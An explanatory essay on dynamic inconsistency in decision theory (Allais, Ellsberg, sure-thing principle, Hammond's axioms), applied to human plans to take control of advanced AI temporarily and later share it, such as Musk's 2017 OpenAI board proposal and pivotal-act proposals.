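# Dynamic inconsistency and plans to concentrate control of AI temporarily

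## Decisions made in stages: the background

Dynamic inconsistency arises when a person adopts a plan, learns nothing they had not allowed for, keeps the same values, and still comes to prefer abandoning the plan partway through. Economists and philosophers have studied it mostly in small problems about lotteries and urns, but it bears on any plan whose last step is hard to carry out. One such plan is for a person or small group to take control of advanced AI temporarily and share that control afterwards. Whether a planner who dislikes risk, or dislikes acting on unknown odds, can trust their own plan to take power now and give it up later depends partly on which theory of rational choice they follow. The standard theory is expected utility theory, and theories that permit a special dislike of risk or of unknown odds depart from it.

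### Utility, probability and expected utility

Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to construct it using three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the person a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until they are indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so if we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4. The construction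 doesn't require the person to be selfish, so it also applies to a planner who cares only about how humanity fares.

Probabilities measure how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is. Sometimes the set-up determines them. If 30 of the 90 balls in an urn are red, the chance of drawing red is one in three. In most real decisions the chooser has to judge the probabilities, and even a mountaineer with good weather statistics has to judge how far those statistics apply to tomorrow. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* contains the best-known version of the theory, inferred such judgements from preferences between bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather thinks rain is more likely. If the person's preferences obey all of Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits them.

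According to expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, discusses a bet on a fair coin that wins $200 or loses $100. A person who owns $100 and whose utility for money is its square root would decline this bet, although it gains $50 on average. Accepting would leave them with nothing or with $300, for an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66, while declining leaves them with $100, which has a utility of 10.

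Expected utility theory thus allows for caution, but only the caution that comes from the shape of the utility function, where each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. It does not allow for any additional dislike of risk.

### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree represents a decision made in stages. It contains choice nodes, where the person picks a branch, and chance nodes, where something outside the person's control determines the branch. Suppose the mountaineer must decide this evening whether to stay in the valley, which has utility 5, or walk up to a high camp. If she goes to the camp, she reaches a chance node, where the morning is clear with probability 0.6 and stormy with probability 0.4. In either weather, she then reaches another choice node, where she can try for the summit or turn back. Trying for the summit has utility 10 on a clear day and 0 in a storm,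 and turning back has utility 4 in either weather.

A plan, or strategy, fixes in advance a choice for every point at which the person may have to choose. The mountaineer has five plans. She can stay in the valley, or she can walk up and follow one of four rules for whether to climb on a clear morning and on a stormy one. Walking up and climbing only if it is clear has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, while climbing in any weather has 6. If she adopts the plan worth 7.6 and wakes to a storm, turning back has a utility of 4 and climbing has 0, so she still prefers what she planned. This agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because a plan's expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each kind of morning, and improving one term improves the total whatever the other term is.

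One can also write the problem as a table, with a row for each plan and a column for each kind of weather. The table presents a plan as a single act chosen once, whereas the tree shows that the mountaineer will choose again at the camp. By then, a person whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory may want to depart from the plan. Theorists disagree about what someone who foresees this should do, and their answers are called naive, sophisticated and resolute choice.

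### The sure-thing principle and independence

In Savage's theory, the property that keeps the mountaineer to her plan is called the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman, which Richard Jeffrey quotes in *The Sure Thing Principle*. The man is thinking of buying some real estate and believes that the coming presidential election affects how attractive it is. He realizes that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

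Stated exactly, the sure-thing principle is that a preference between two acts should not depend on the states in which they give the same outcome. Suppose two bets both pay $20 if it rains and differ only in what they pay if it stays dry. Replacing the $20 in both bets with $500, or with nothing, should not change which bet a person prefers. The principle applies to preferences held before learning about the weather. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, distinguish it from the less demanding rule that someone who has learnt that it stayed dry should stop caring what the bets would have paid in the rain. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle are compatible with that rule.

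When the probabilities are known, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle is the independence axiom. Gustafsson gives a version of it in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, in which a person who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, if Z has the same probability in both. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should therefore prefer a 30% chance of Cardiff to a 30% chance of Bangkok, if the other 70% brings the same consolation prize in both cases.

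This is hard to fault in simple cases. Ahmed, in his review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, imagines a person who prefers one lottery ticket to another and must choose between two bets on a coin. The bets give different tickets on heads and the same thing on tails. Surely the person should want the bet with the ticket they prefer, whatever their reasons for preferring it.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries fit the expected utility formula if and only if those preferences satisfy the independence axiom and three other conditions. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), must not rank them in a circle (transitivity), and must be willing to risk even a very bad outcome for a modest gain if the chance of that outcome is small enough (continuity). Anyone who meets these three conditions but departs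 from expected utility must therefore violate independence.

### The Allais choices

Many people do break it. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. One ticket out of 100 will be drawn, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
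| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A person chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D. A pays one million for certain. B has a 10% chance of paying five million and a 1% chance of paying nothing, and pays one million otherwise. C has an 11% chance of paying one million, and D has a 10% chance of paying five million; otherwise, both pay nothing. The usual choices are A and D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects (59%) showed this pattern. The sample was small, but other studies from the 1960s and 1970s confirmed the effect.

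Cover the last column of the table and the conflict with the sure-thing principle is plain: A becomes the same as C, and B the same as D. The algebra gives the same result. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of one and five million. An expected-utility maximiser takes A over B only if

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), that is, 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5).

The same person takes D over C only if 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), which is the reverse.

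The diminishing value of money doesn't explain preferring both A to B and D to C. If one million has utility 1 and five million has utility 2, B beats A by 1.09 to 1, and D beats C by 0.20 to 0.11. If five million has utility 1.05 instead, A beats B by 1 to 0.995, but C also beats D, by 0.11 to 0.105. Both preferences flip when five million has utility 1.1, so no assignment of utilities favors A and D together.

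### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described a problem in which, unlike in the Allais problem, people don't know all the odds. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of four bets pays $100 if the ball is a colour that bet covers.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
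|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. In both cases they preferred the bet whose odds they knew. Red has a chance of exactly 1/3, while black's chance could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Black or yellow has a chance of exactly 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

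For an expected-utility maximiser who would rather have $100 than nothing, preferring red to black means giving red the higher probability. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow). Yellow cancels, so black must have the higher probability, which contradicts the first preference. Like the Allais choices, these violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn. The conflict is deeper than in the Allais case because no single probability function accounts for the usual choices from the urn, whereas a person who makes the Allais choices may still have ordinary probabilities and combine them with utilities in an unusual way.

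### Whether the choices are reasonable

Allais thought a rational person could choose in these ways. This matters to a careful planner, who could largely ignore the patterns if they were mere slips, like errors in arithmetic. Mongin (2017), a study of the 1952 Paris conference on risk from which the paradox came, argues that Allais meant the paradox as an argument about "the rational man" and that later decision theorists turned it into a refutation of expected utility as a description of behaviour. For Allais, consistency meant pursuing ends that do not contradict one another by means that suit them. He thought this required people to rank lotteries in an orderly way and to prefer plainly better odds, but he found no good argument for anything as strong as independence. So he looked at the choices of people who seemed rational in other respects.

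Savage himself made the choices that his axioms forbid when Allais put the problem to him in Paris. On reflection he decided that he had made a mistake, like someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs, and he kept his axioms. His change of mind shows that a person can come to regret the Allais choices, but not that everyone must.

People who stick to A and D usually say that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when the alternative is a certain million than when nothing is the likely result anyway. John Broome replies that this difference is part of the outcome. Someone who turns down a sure million and gets nothing also feels regret, and if the description of B includes that regret, choosing A and D no longer violates independence. This reconciles the choice with expected utility theory, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, outcomes can be redescribed this way for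 any apparent violation, and a theory that fits every possible choice doesn't rule any out. Buchak, a philosopher, defends the choice without appealing to regret. On this view, ending up with nothing is equally bad in B and in D, but a reasonable person may still care how the good and bad outcomes of a gamble are spread across its possibilities.

The case for the urn choices is that people make them knowingly. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and held that a simple decision rule describes it. Elga and Gustafsson give a medical example in which a patient must pick one of three procedures, each of which will either cure or kill. Doctors have studied one thoroughly and know that its chance of success is exactly 50%. The other two are untried, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would work. Plenty of people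 would prefer the studied procedure to either untried one. An expected-utility maximiser cannot prefer it to both, because the untried procedures' probabilities of success must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Elga and Gustafsson argue against the preference because a person who has it can end up giving away, for no gain, something they could have kept without losing anything.

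Theories that permit the Allais or the Ellsberg choices each change one part of the expected utility calculation. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Buchak summarises in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), holds that rational choice depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as their utilities and probabilities. A person who is risk-averse in this sense weights good but improbable outcomes by less than their probabilities, even if each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last.

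Theories of ambiguity aversion drop the assumption that one probability function represents a person's beliefs, and allow unknown odds to count against an option. In maxmin expected utility, a leading example, the person considers a set of probability functions and judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it.

Critics of both departures have tried to show their faults by examining decisions made in stages. Bradley and Stefánsson write that this debate began with whether the consequences of the Allais choices in sequential decisions show those choices to be irrational, and that it has more recently extended to the preferences people show in Ellsberg's problem.

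## Plans to concentrate control of AI for a time

Temporary concentration means taking control of advanced AI for a period and then sharing it. Like the mountaineer's decision, this one is made in stages. Someone first chooses whether to take control, events follow that nobody fully determines, and later whoever holds the power chooses whether to give it up. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

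A full description of such a plan covers who takes control, what the period is for, what fact or date ends it, and who then receives power. Planners can easily leave the last two vague, but without them the handover has no definite place in the decision tree. Everyone can check a fixed date, such as 1 January 2035, although the job may be unfinished by then. A condition such as "when it is safe" fits the purpose better, but the people in power will probably judge whether it has been met. An elected assembly could receive control of an AI system, but "humanity" could do so only through some body that acts for it.

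The main proposals differ a good deal in how many of the four parts they fill in.

| Proposal | Who takes control | What the period is for | What ends it | Who then receives power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI | Musk, with four of seven board seats | Starting a company to build AGI | New directors join the board | A board of 12 to 16 people |
| Ending the danger first | Whichever group has the means | Stopping anyone from destroying the world with AI | The danger becomes very small | A process that nobody has designed yet |
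| A single Western project | One project close to the US government | Less racing and better security | Nothing in the merger itself | Nobody in particular |
| A secure ruler | One person or a few people with obedient AI | Keeping dangerous AI out of many hands | Only the ruler's own choice | Whomever the ruler chooses, if anyone |

### Musk's plan for OpenAI's board

The most concrete promise dates from 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory and its founders wanted a for-profit company to raise money to build AGI. Elon Musk, who co-chaired and helped fund OpenAI, negotiated the terms with his co-founders Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) published emails from the negotiation while Musk was suing it.

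In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats and he would have the right to fill four. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly," he wrote. New investors and independent directors would join until the board had about 12 members, or 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his share of the votes would fall from four-sevenths to a quarter, the lowest share he said he would be comfortable with. He also accepted that the founders should probably lose if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them.

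The voting rule weakened this promise. Adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a change. If Musk's four appointees voted with him, he could have rejected every candidate who threatened his majority, and even on a board of 16 he could have blocked any further change in membership. The plan also set no date. Nine days earlier, Brockman and Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, had discussed when, if ever, the board would become a traditional one.

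On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They feared that as the company came closer to building it, he would choose to keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had said that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They also thought it unwise to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures would not. Musk ended the talks within minutes, so it is unknown whether he would have kept his promise.

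OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, chose which emails to publish, but the co-founders' email also appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a copy from the court record, with the same wording on control. The email is good evidence of what the co-founders feared, but it doesn't show what Musk would have done. It also isn't clear that they feared he would change his mind. They conceded that he did not currently intend to keep control, but the example they gave was his insistence on being chief executive although he said he hated the job. That insistence could also mean he had wanted lasting control from the start.

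### Ending the danger first

A more ambitious proposal starts from the fear that somebody will soon destroy the world with AI, perhaps by accident. Its supporters would ideally have a competent worldwide body manage the technology. Since there isn't one, they argue that the first group able to end the danger should do so. People who work on AI risk call such an intervention a pivotal act.

The group should then make no lasting decisions while the danger is pressing, because its members share the moral blind spots of their time. If the Romans had been able to make their morality permanent, we might still have slavery. After the danger has passed, the group should hand the large questions about the future to some process that lets people keep reflecting and changing their minds. An immediate, binding vote of all humanity would not work, because it would lock in today's opinions.

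Supporters have reasons to expect the group to keep to this. People who managed to make advanced AI safe would have to be unusually competent and clear-headed, and such people would tend to see why they should not rule. Many AI safety researchers already hold that if the job is done properly, it shouldn't matter who does it. That view is some evidence of what they intend now, but weaker evidence of what they would do once they had power. Skill at a technical problem may also have little to do with willingness to give up power.

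One candidate for what would follow is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is ultimately of value. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have both written about the idea. The reference entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the period might last, which range from thousands to millions of years. In Ord's scheme, as the entry describes it, the reflection begins only after humanity has drastically reduced existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

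A long reflection doesn't require a small group to hold power beforehand. But if a group did take power to end the danger, it would be supposed to hand over once the risks were low enough, and that condition is hard to apply. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill's description of a state in which the risks are down to "basically zero". It also gives Ord's estimates of the risk of extinction, about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for this one. A group that accepted twentieth-century levels of risk would hand over much sooner than a group that waited for nearly zero, and both could claim to be following the plan.

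### Concentration without a promised handover

Some proposals would concentrate control with no set end. One is to merge the AGI projects of the United States and its allies into a single project that would work closely with the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, gives arguments for and against this. With no Western competitors, the project would have less reason to rush. Pooling computing power might widen the American lead over China, which would give the United States time to pause at a dangerous moment, and one project might be easier to protect from theft. But China might centralise in response, a merged project could be slow and bureaucratic, and its greater value would attract more serious attacks.

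The project could still share some of its power as it went along by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The government could also restrict the project's lobbying and its investments in media companies. Forethought worries that such arrangements would be "easier to go back on" than competition. When several companies compete, each has to offer good systems or lose customers. A single project would share its systems only because a policy required it to, and it might ignore the policy once it had enough power. A promise to share control later has the same weakness. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that merging the projects would do more harm than good.

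The most optimistic case for concentration requires no handover. Suppose superintelligent AI reliably obeys one person whom nobody can overthrow. Many past rulers were cruel because they needed other people's labour or land, or because they feared for themselves and their families if they lost power. Others caused famines because their subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with secure power and an honest superintelligent adviser would have none of these problems, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. If most people wish others more good than harm, then most rulers in this position would treat people well, and decades of safety and reflection might make them better still.

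Someone who accepts this argument might put the chance of a good outcome at 90% or more, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at between 1% and 10%. These figures can only be guesses, because nobody has ever held power of this kind. The security that is meant to make the ruler generous also makes a binding promise to step down less likely, since a ruler whose power is already secure has little reason to give up the freedom to change course. Any later handover would therefore depend on whether the ruler wants to share power when the time comes.

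Critics think history shows that unaccountable rulers tend to treat people badly. King Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, apparently because he had much more power over the Congolese. A ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to exploit people as Leopold did for rubber, but might still prefer other creatures to them, or impose a religion or ideology on them for their own good. Critics also doubt that the ruler would keep an honest adviser, since rulers have usually wanted advisers who agree with them. And if there were several such rulers, those who spent the least on ordinary people might outcompete the rest.

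Past cruelty doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can explain it. The optimist's case depends on how people behave when they are completely secure, and there are no historical examples of people in that position.

### The case for and against concentrating at all

The main reasons for concentrating control concern dangers that competition makes worse. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several. A sole developer of AI would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. If only one actor had the most dangerous systems, fewer people could misuse them to make bioweapons.

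Sharing AI widely is more worrying if it can invent new weapons. If even one kind of weapon favours the attacker, a single malicious owner could do enormous damage. Preventing that might require watching everyone, which would itself concentrate power. People who favour wide access reply that defences improve too. If someone designs a virus with AI, others can use AI to design a cure, and states would probably notice anyone building something as large as a nuclear bomb. Neither side can be very sure, because the answer depends on how attack and defence will compare for weapons that do not exist yet.

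80,000 Hours argues against concentration by pointing to what small groups have done with unchecked power. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even a ruler who began with good intentions would be tempted to backtrack whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so. Part of the reason may be that people behave decently because they depend on others and care what others think of them, and absolute power weakens both pressures. Mistakes would also be hard to reverse, because strikes and uprisings lose their force if AI does the work and the fighting.

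Some objections apply even if the ruler is kind. Everyone else would live at the ruler's discretion, and so would be unfree in the way a slave is unfree even under a kind master. Rivals might also take greater risks to win so much power, or to stop someone else from winning it. And regulation, agreements between countries and better methods for making AI safe could all help with the dangers of competition while leaving several projects in existence.

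Concentrating control of AI would bring much of its benefit while the danger was acute, but much of the harm depends on the concentration lasting. So a brief concentration can look better than a permanent one or none. This works only if the holder of power hands over control, and some of the reasons for taking it may still hold when the handover is due. AI that can design bioweapons will be no safer to share in ten years unless someone has found a good defence. The holder would then have to weigh the risk of sharing the AI against the risk of keeping control concentrated.

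### How a promised handover can fail

Musk's plan and the plan to end the danger first both include a promise to share power. A merged Western project or a secure ruler might also share power, but neither arrangement includes such a promise, so outsiders can only hope for it. Dynamic inconsistency threatens only plans that include a handover, because the people in control may later decide not to carry it out. Whether anyone could enforce the promise is a separate question.

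A promised handover can also fail without dynamic inconsistency. The planner may have lied, or years in power may have changed their values. Something they had not allowed for may have happened, such as a sudden advance by a rival country, or someone else may be in charge by then. In a case of dynamic inconsistency, the planner comes to prefer keeping the power even though none of these things has happened.

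No published work seems to apply the theory of dynamic choice to plans for controlling AI, so applying it there means extrapolating from problems about lotteries and urns. This is easiest to defend when a plan states what ends the period of concentrated control and who receives power, because one can then draw the decision tree and ask what the holder will prefer at the last node. A plan to return power to humanity once the world is safe could correspond to many different trees, and the holder could keep power indefinitely without ever clearly breaking the promise.

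## What dynamic consistency requires

Someone who makes the Allais choices faces a problem when part of the uncertainty is resolved before she acts. Suppose one of Allais's 100 tickets is drawn, and an announcer says whether its number is above 11. If it is, she receives a fixed prize. If it isn't, she must choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million and one chance in eleven of nothing. The fixed prize is $1 million in the rich version of this decision tree and nothing in the poor version. Each plan is equivalent to one of the four original bets.

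| | Tickets 12–100 pay | Planning to take the million | Planning to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich version | $1 million | same as A | same as B |
| Poor version | nothing | same as C | same as D |

A person who prefers A to B and D to C would plan to take the million in the rich version and to gamble in the poor one. But after the announcement, she faces the same options in both.

### The three conditions

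Dynamic consistency means that the plan a person prefers at the start is still the one she prefers at every node it leads to. Separability means that her choice at a node depends only on what can still happen, so she makes the same choice at any two nodes with the same outcomes and probabilities ahead. Reduction means that she values a gamble with several stages by the final probability of each outcome. She therefore values a plan in the poor version as much as a single bet with the same final probabilities. Where the probabilities are unknown, reduction means that she values a plan as much as the single act that gives the plan's outcome in each state.

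Someone with the Allais preferences must break at least one of these conditions. Ines, Omar and Ruth, for example, all prefer A to B and D to C.

Ines breaks dynamic consistency. In the poor version she plans to gamble, because she prefers D to C. When she hears that her ticket is 11 or lower, she takes the million she can now have for certain. She had planned for this announcement, and her tastes have not changed.

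Omar violates separability. As he planned, he takes the million in the rich version and gambles in the poor one. His options after the announcement are the same in both versions, so his choice depends on the prize he would have received if his ticket had been higher.

Ruth violates reduction. In both versions, she plans to take the million and then takes it. But if she had to choose between C and D before any announcement, she would pick D. She prefers the plan that amounts to C only because she will hear the announcement before she acts.

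Writers differ on whether Ines could become consistent by foreseeing what she will do and planning to take the million. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, count her as consistent because she would then carry out the plan she adopted. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, does not, because it would not be the plan she likes best at the start. Etchart-Vincent's stricter usage suits the handover better, since a planner who likes the plan to take power and share it, but drops it because they know they would not share, has still had to give up the plan they wanted.

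### Why the three conditions lead to independence

The conflict doesn't depend on Allais's prizes. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, and let Z be anything else. In a decision tree, she reaches a choice between X and Y with probability p and otherwise receives Z.

1. By separability, Z no longer matters once she is at the node. She chooses as if X and Y were the whole problem, and picks X.
2. By dynamic consistency, she must prefer the plan of choosing X from the start. If she liked the plan of choosing Y at least as much, Y would be among her best plans, and she would abandon it at the node.
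3. By reduction, the plan of choosing X is worth the same to her as the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z, and the plan of choosing Y the same as pY + (1 − p)Z.

She therefore prefers the first lottery to the second, as independence requires. If she meets the three conditions in every tree of this kind, and her preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, then she maximises expected utility, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

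The same steps lead to the sure-thing principle when an event of unknown probability replaces p. Suppose an announcer says whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and if it isn't, a person bets on red or black. With the usual preferences, she plans to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays $100. By separability, once she learns the ball isn't yellow, she makes the same bet whatever yellow would have paid, so she must depart from one of these plans.

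The published versions of the result start from different assumptions. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, give the version closest to the steps above. As Etchart-Vincent restates it, a person with complete, transitive and continuous preferences who satisfies reduction and separability is dynamically consistent if and only if she obeys independence. The result therefore also implies that an expected-utility maximiser will still want to follow her plan when the time comes.

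Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, assumed less about preferences and more about behaviour, starting from a rule that specifies the acceptable choices at every node. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out three axioms for this rule. It must cover every possible finite tree. It must allow the same choices at a node whether one considers the whole tree or only the part that remains. The third axiom, which Hammond called consequentialism, requires the rule to lead to the same lotteries over outcomes in any two trees that offer the same lotteries. From these axioms he derived a complete and transitive ranking that obeys independence and, where some probabilities are unknown, a form of the sure-thing principle.

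Expected utility also requires continuity. Without it, the rule could rank plans by their chance of the best outcome, however small the difference, and use the chance of the second-best outcome only to break ties.

Hammond's consequentialism is stronger than separability, though many economists call both "consequentialism". Separability concerns what a person does at a node, whereas Hammond's axiom also makes the shape of the tree irrelevant. In the poor version, a person can end up with C or D whether she commits herself before the announcement or chooses after it, so the axiom requires the same result either way. This requires reduction, and it also requires her later choices to match what she would have committed herself to. Hammond's condition on the remaining part of the tree plays the role of separability. Omar violates that condition, while Ines and Ruth satisfy it and violate consequentialism.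 Ines and Ruth act identically in both versions and differ only in their preferences between plans at the start.

Hammond's theorem shows that a complete ranking can describe a person's behaviour, but not that she needs one when she deliberates. The rule must always give an acceptable option, so someone who cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily will look like someone who finds them equally good. Anthony DiGiovanni raised this limit in a comment on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026), a summary of Hammond's 1988 paper.

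In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) dealt with unknown probabilities, keeping Savage's other axioms but replacing the sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency. The person's beliefs must then fit a single probability function, which she updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. This excludes the usual choices from the urn but doesn't by itself exclude the Allais choices.

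### Which condition each theory gives up

Risk-weighted expected utility and maxmin expected utility begin as theories of single choices. Because they permit violations of independence or the sure-thing principle, anyone who applies them to all decision trees must give up one of the three conditions, and the formulas for single choices don't determine which one.

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, sort the proposals by which condition they give up. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra give up dynamic consistency, as does Jean-Yves Jaffray in a method for updating beliefs. Edward McClennen gives up separability. Machina (1989) also gives it up in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, holding that a risk a person has borne can still matter after it has passed. Uzi Segal, among others, gives up reduction and lets the order and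 timing of events affect a gamble's value. Etchart-Vincent notes that this makes decision trees harder to calculate, although people in experiments often violate reduction.

Sarin and Wakker also asked how far a theory can depart from expected utility if a person works backwards from the last node, keeping both separability and dynamic consistency. They required the same type of theory to describe her choices at each node and her ranking of whole plans. Maxmin expected utility can meet this requirement at every stage if the set of probability functions for the whole tree is built by combining the sets at each chance node. Rank-dependent theories, which have the same mathematical form as Buchak's, can depart from expected utility only at the last stage. A planner who follows such a theory would have to treat every earlier chance event, including any before the handover, as an expected-utility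 maximiser does.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the usual case against ambiguity aversion rests on a mistaken account of the person's plan. He imagines an investor in a company testing a drug who knows that the chance of a regular result is one in three, but not how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad. The standard argument assumes she expects the company to report only whether the result is bad. If she thinks it might report nothing, she has more than one contingency to plan for, and may prefer different investments depending on what, if anything, the company reports. Her initial preference can match one of these later preferences without matching both.

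Hill proves that if she does expect only that one report, dynamic consistency restricts her beliefs to a form that doesn't produce the Ellsberg preferences. What she expects to learn therefore affects what she can consistently prefer now. Applying this to a handover would require knowing both the date it falls due and what information the holder expects to have then.

### Chances and what counts as an outcome

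Bradley and Stefánsson's defense of people who break the sure-thing principle starts from fairness. Suppose someone must give an indivisible good to one of three people. She can give it to Rosa outright, or toss a coin between Ben and Gita, with a small loss to whoever wins. If a half-chance is worth more than half the good, the toss can be better. For example, if each half-chance is worth 0.6 of the good, the toss creates 1.2 units of value before subtracting the small loss, compared with 1 for giving the good to Rosa.

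Ben wins the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that keeping to the plan is still best, even though Rosa would get slightly more out of the good than Ben because giving it to her avoids the cost. Ben and Gita both benefited from having a real chance, they argue, and ignoring the result would destroy this benefit. For the same reason, the giver shouldn't toss again, since a second toss after every win for Ben would leave him with a one-in-four chance overall and Gita with three in four.

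Whether the giver violates separability depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is only who gets how much, she violates it, because she is acting on a benefit conferred in the past. If an outcome also includes the chances people had, she satisfies separability, at least formally. But reduction then requires outcomes in the one-off version of the problem to include those chances too, and the coin toss there no longer violates the sure-thing principle. Either way, there is no argument from dynamic inconsistency against her preference for fairness. However, someone who thinks Gita gained nothing of value from a lottery she lost will see no reason to respect the result of the coin toss.

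Hammond would count as part of an outcome anything that ought to affect the decision, even whether a person honours an earlier resolution. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies what outcomes include, and he would rather argue about that. In a handover, betraying the people who accepted the concentration of power could count as a bad outcome in itself. A holder who cares about this still has a reason to share power at the last node, but adding it to the description of the tree gives no such reason to a holder who doesn't care.

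A dislike of unknown odds gives a person no similar reason. Once someone betting on the urn learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red could be anywhere from one in three to certainty, so red no longer has the known odds that made it attractive. Bradley and Stefánsson think that someone who sticks to her original plan is ignoring what she has learnt, and that she should instead foresee the change and plan for it, which means giving up reduction. They say the same about Allais. Like Ruth, a person who wants to eliminate risk can do so in both versions by taking the million after the announcement.

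If this is right, a planner who cares about fairness may keep a plan because of what it has already given people, while one who is merely cautious has to predict which plan they will still want to carry out later.

### Four other ways to abandon a handover

Suppose a group takes control of advanced AI in 2030 and plans to share it with an elected assembly on 1 January 2035. The group anticipates two possible findings about a rival's research and plans to share control after either. In 2034 it receives one of these findings and, with its values unchanged, prefers to keep control. This is dynamic inconsistency, but with small changes the example would no longer be a case of it.

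Suppose that in 2034 researchers discover that anyone with access to the AI could build a kind of weapon that nobody had imagined in 2030. The plan had no instruction for this, so a group that delays the handover is responding to unexpected news. Hammond (2024), in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees*, studies decision trees that grow when something happens that the chooser had left out. Even in a famous case, it can be hard to tell whether the tree has grown or the chooser's tastes have changed. Earlier writers treated Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens, as someone whose tastes would change, but Hammond treats his decision as a tree that grew as the sorceress Circe gave him advice. The holder of power has an incentive to call any awkward development unforeseen, but this is harder to do if the plan lists in advance the findings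 that do not justify delay.

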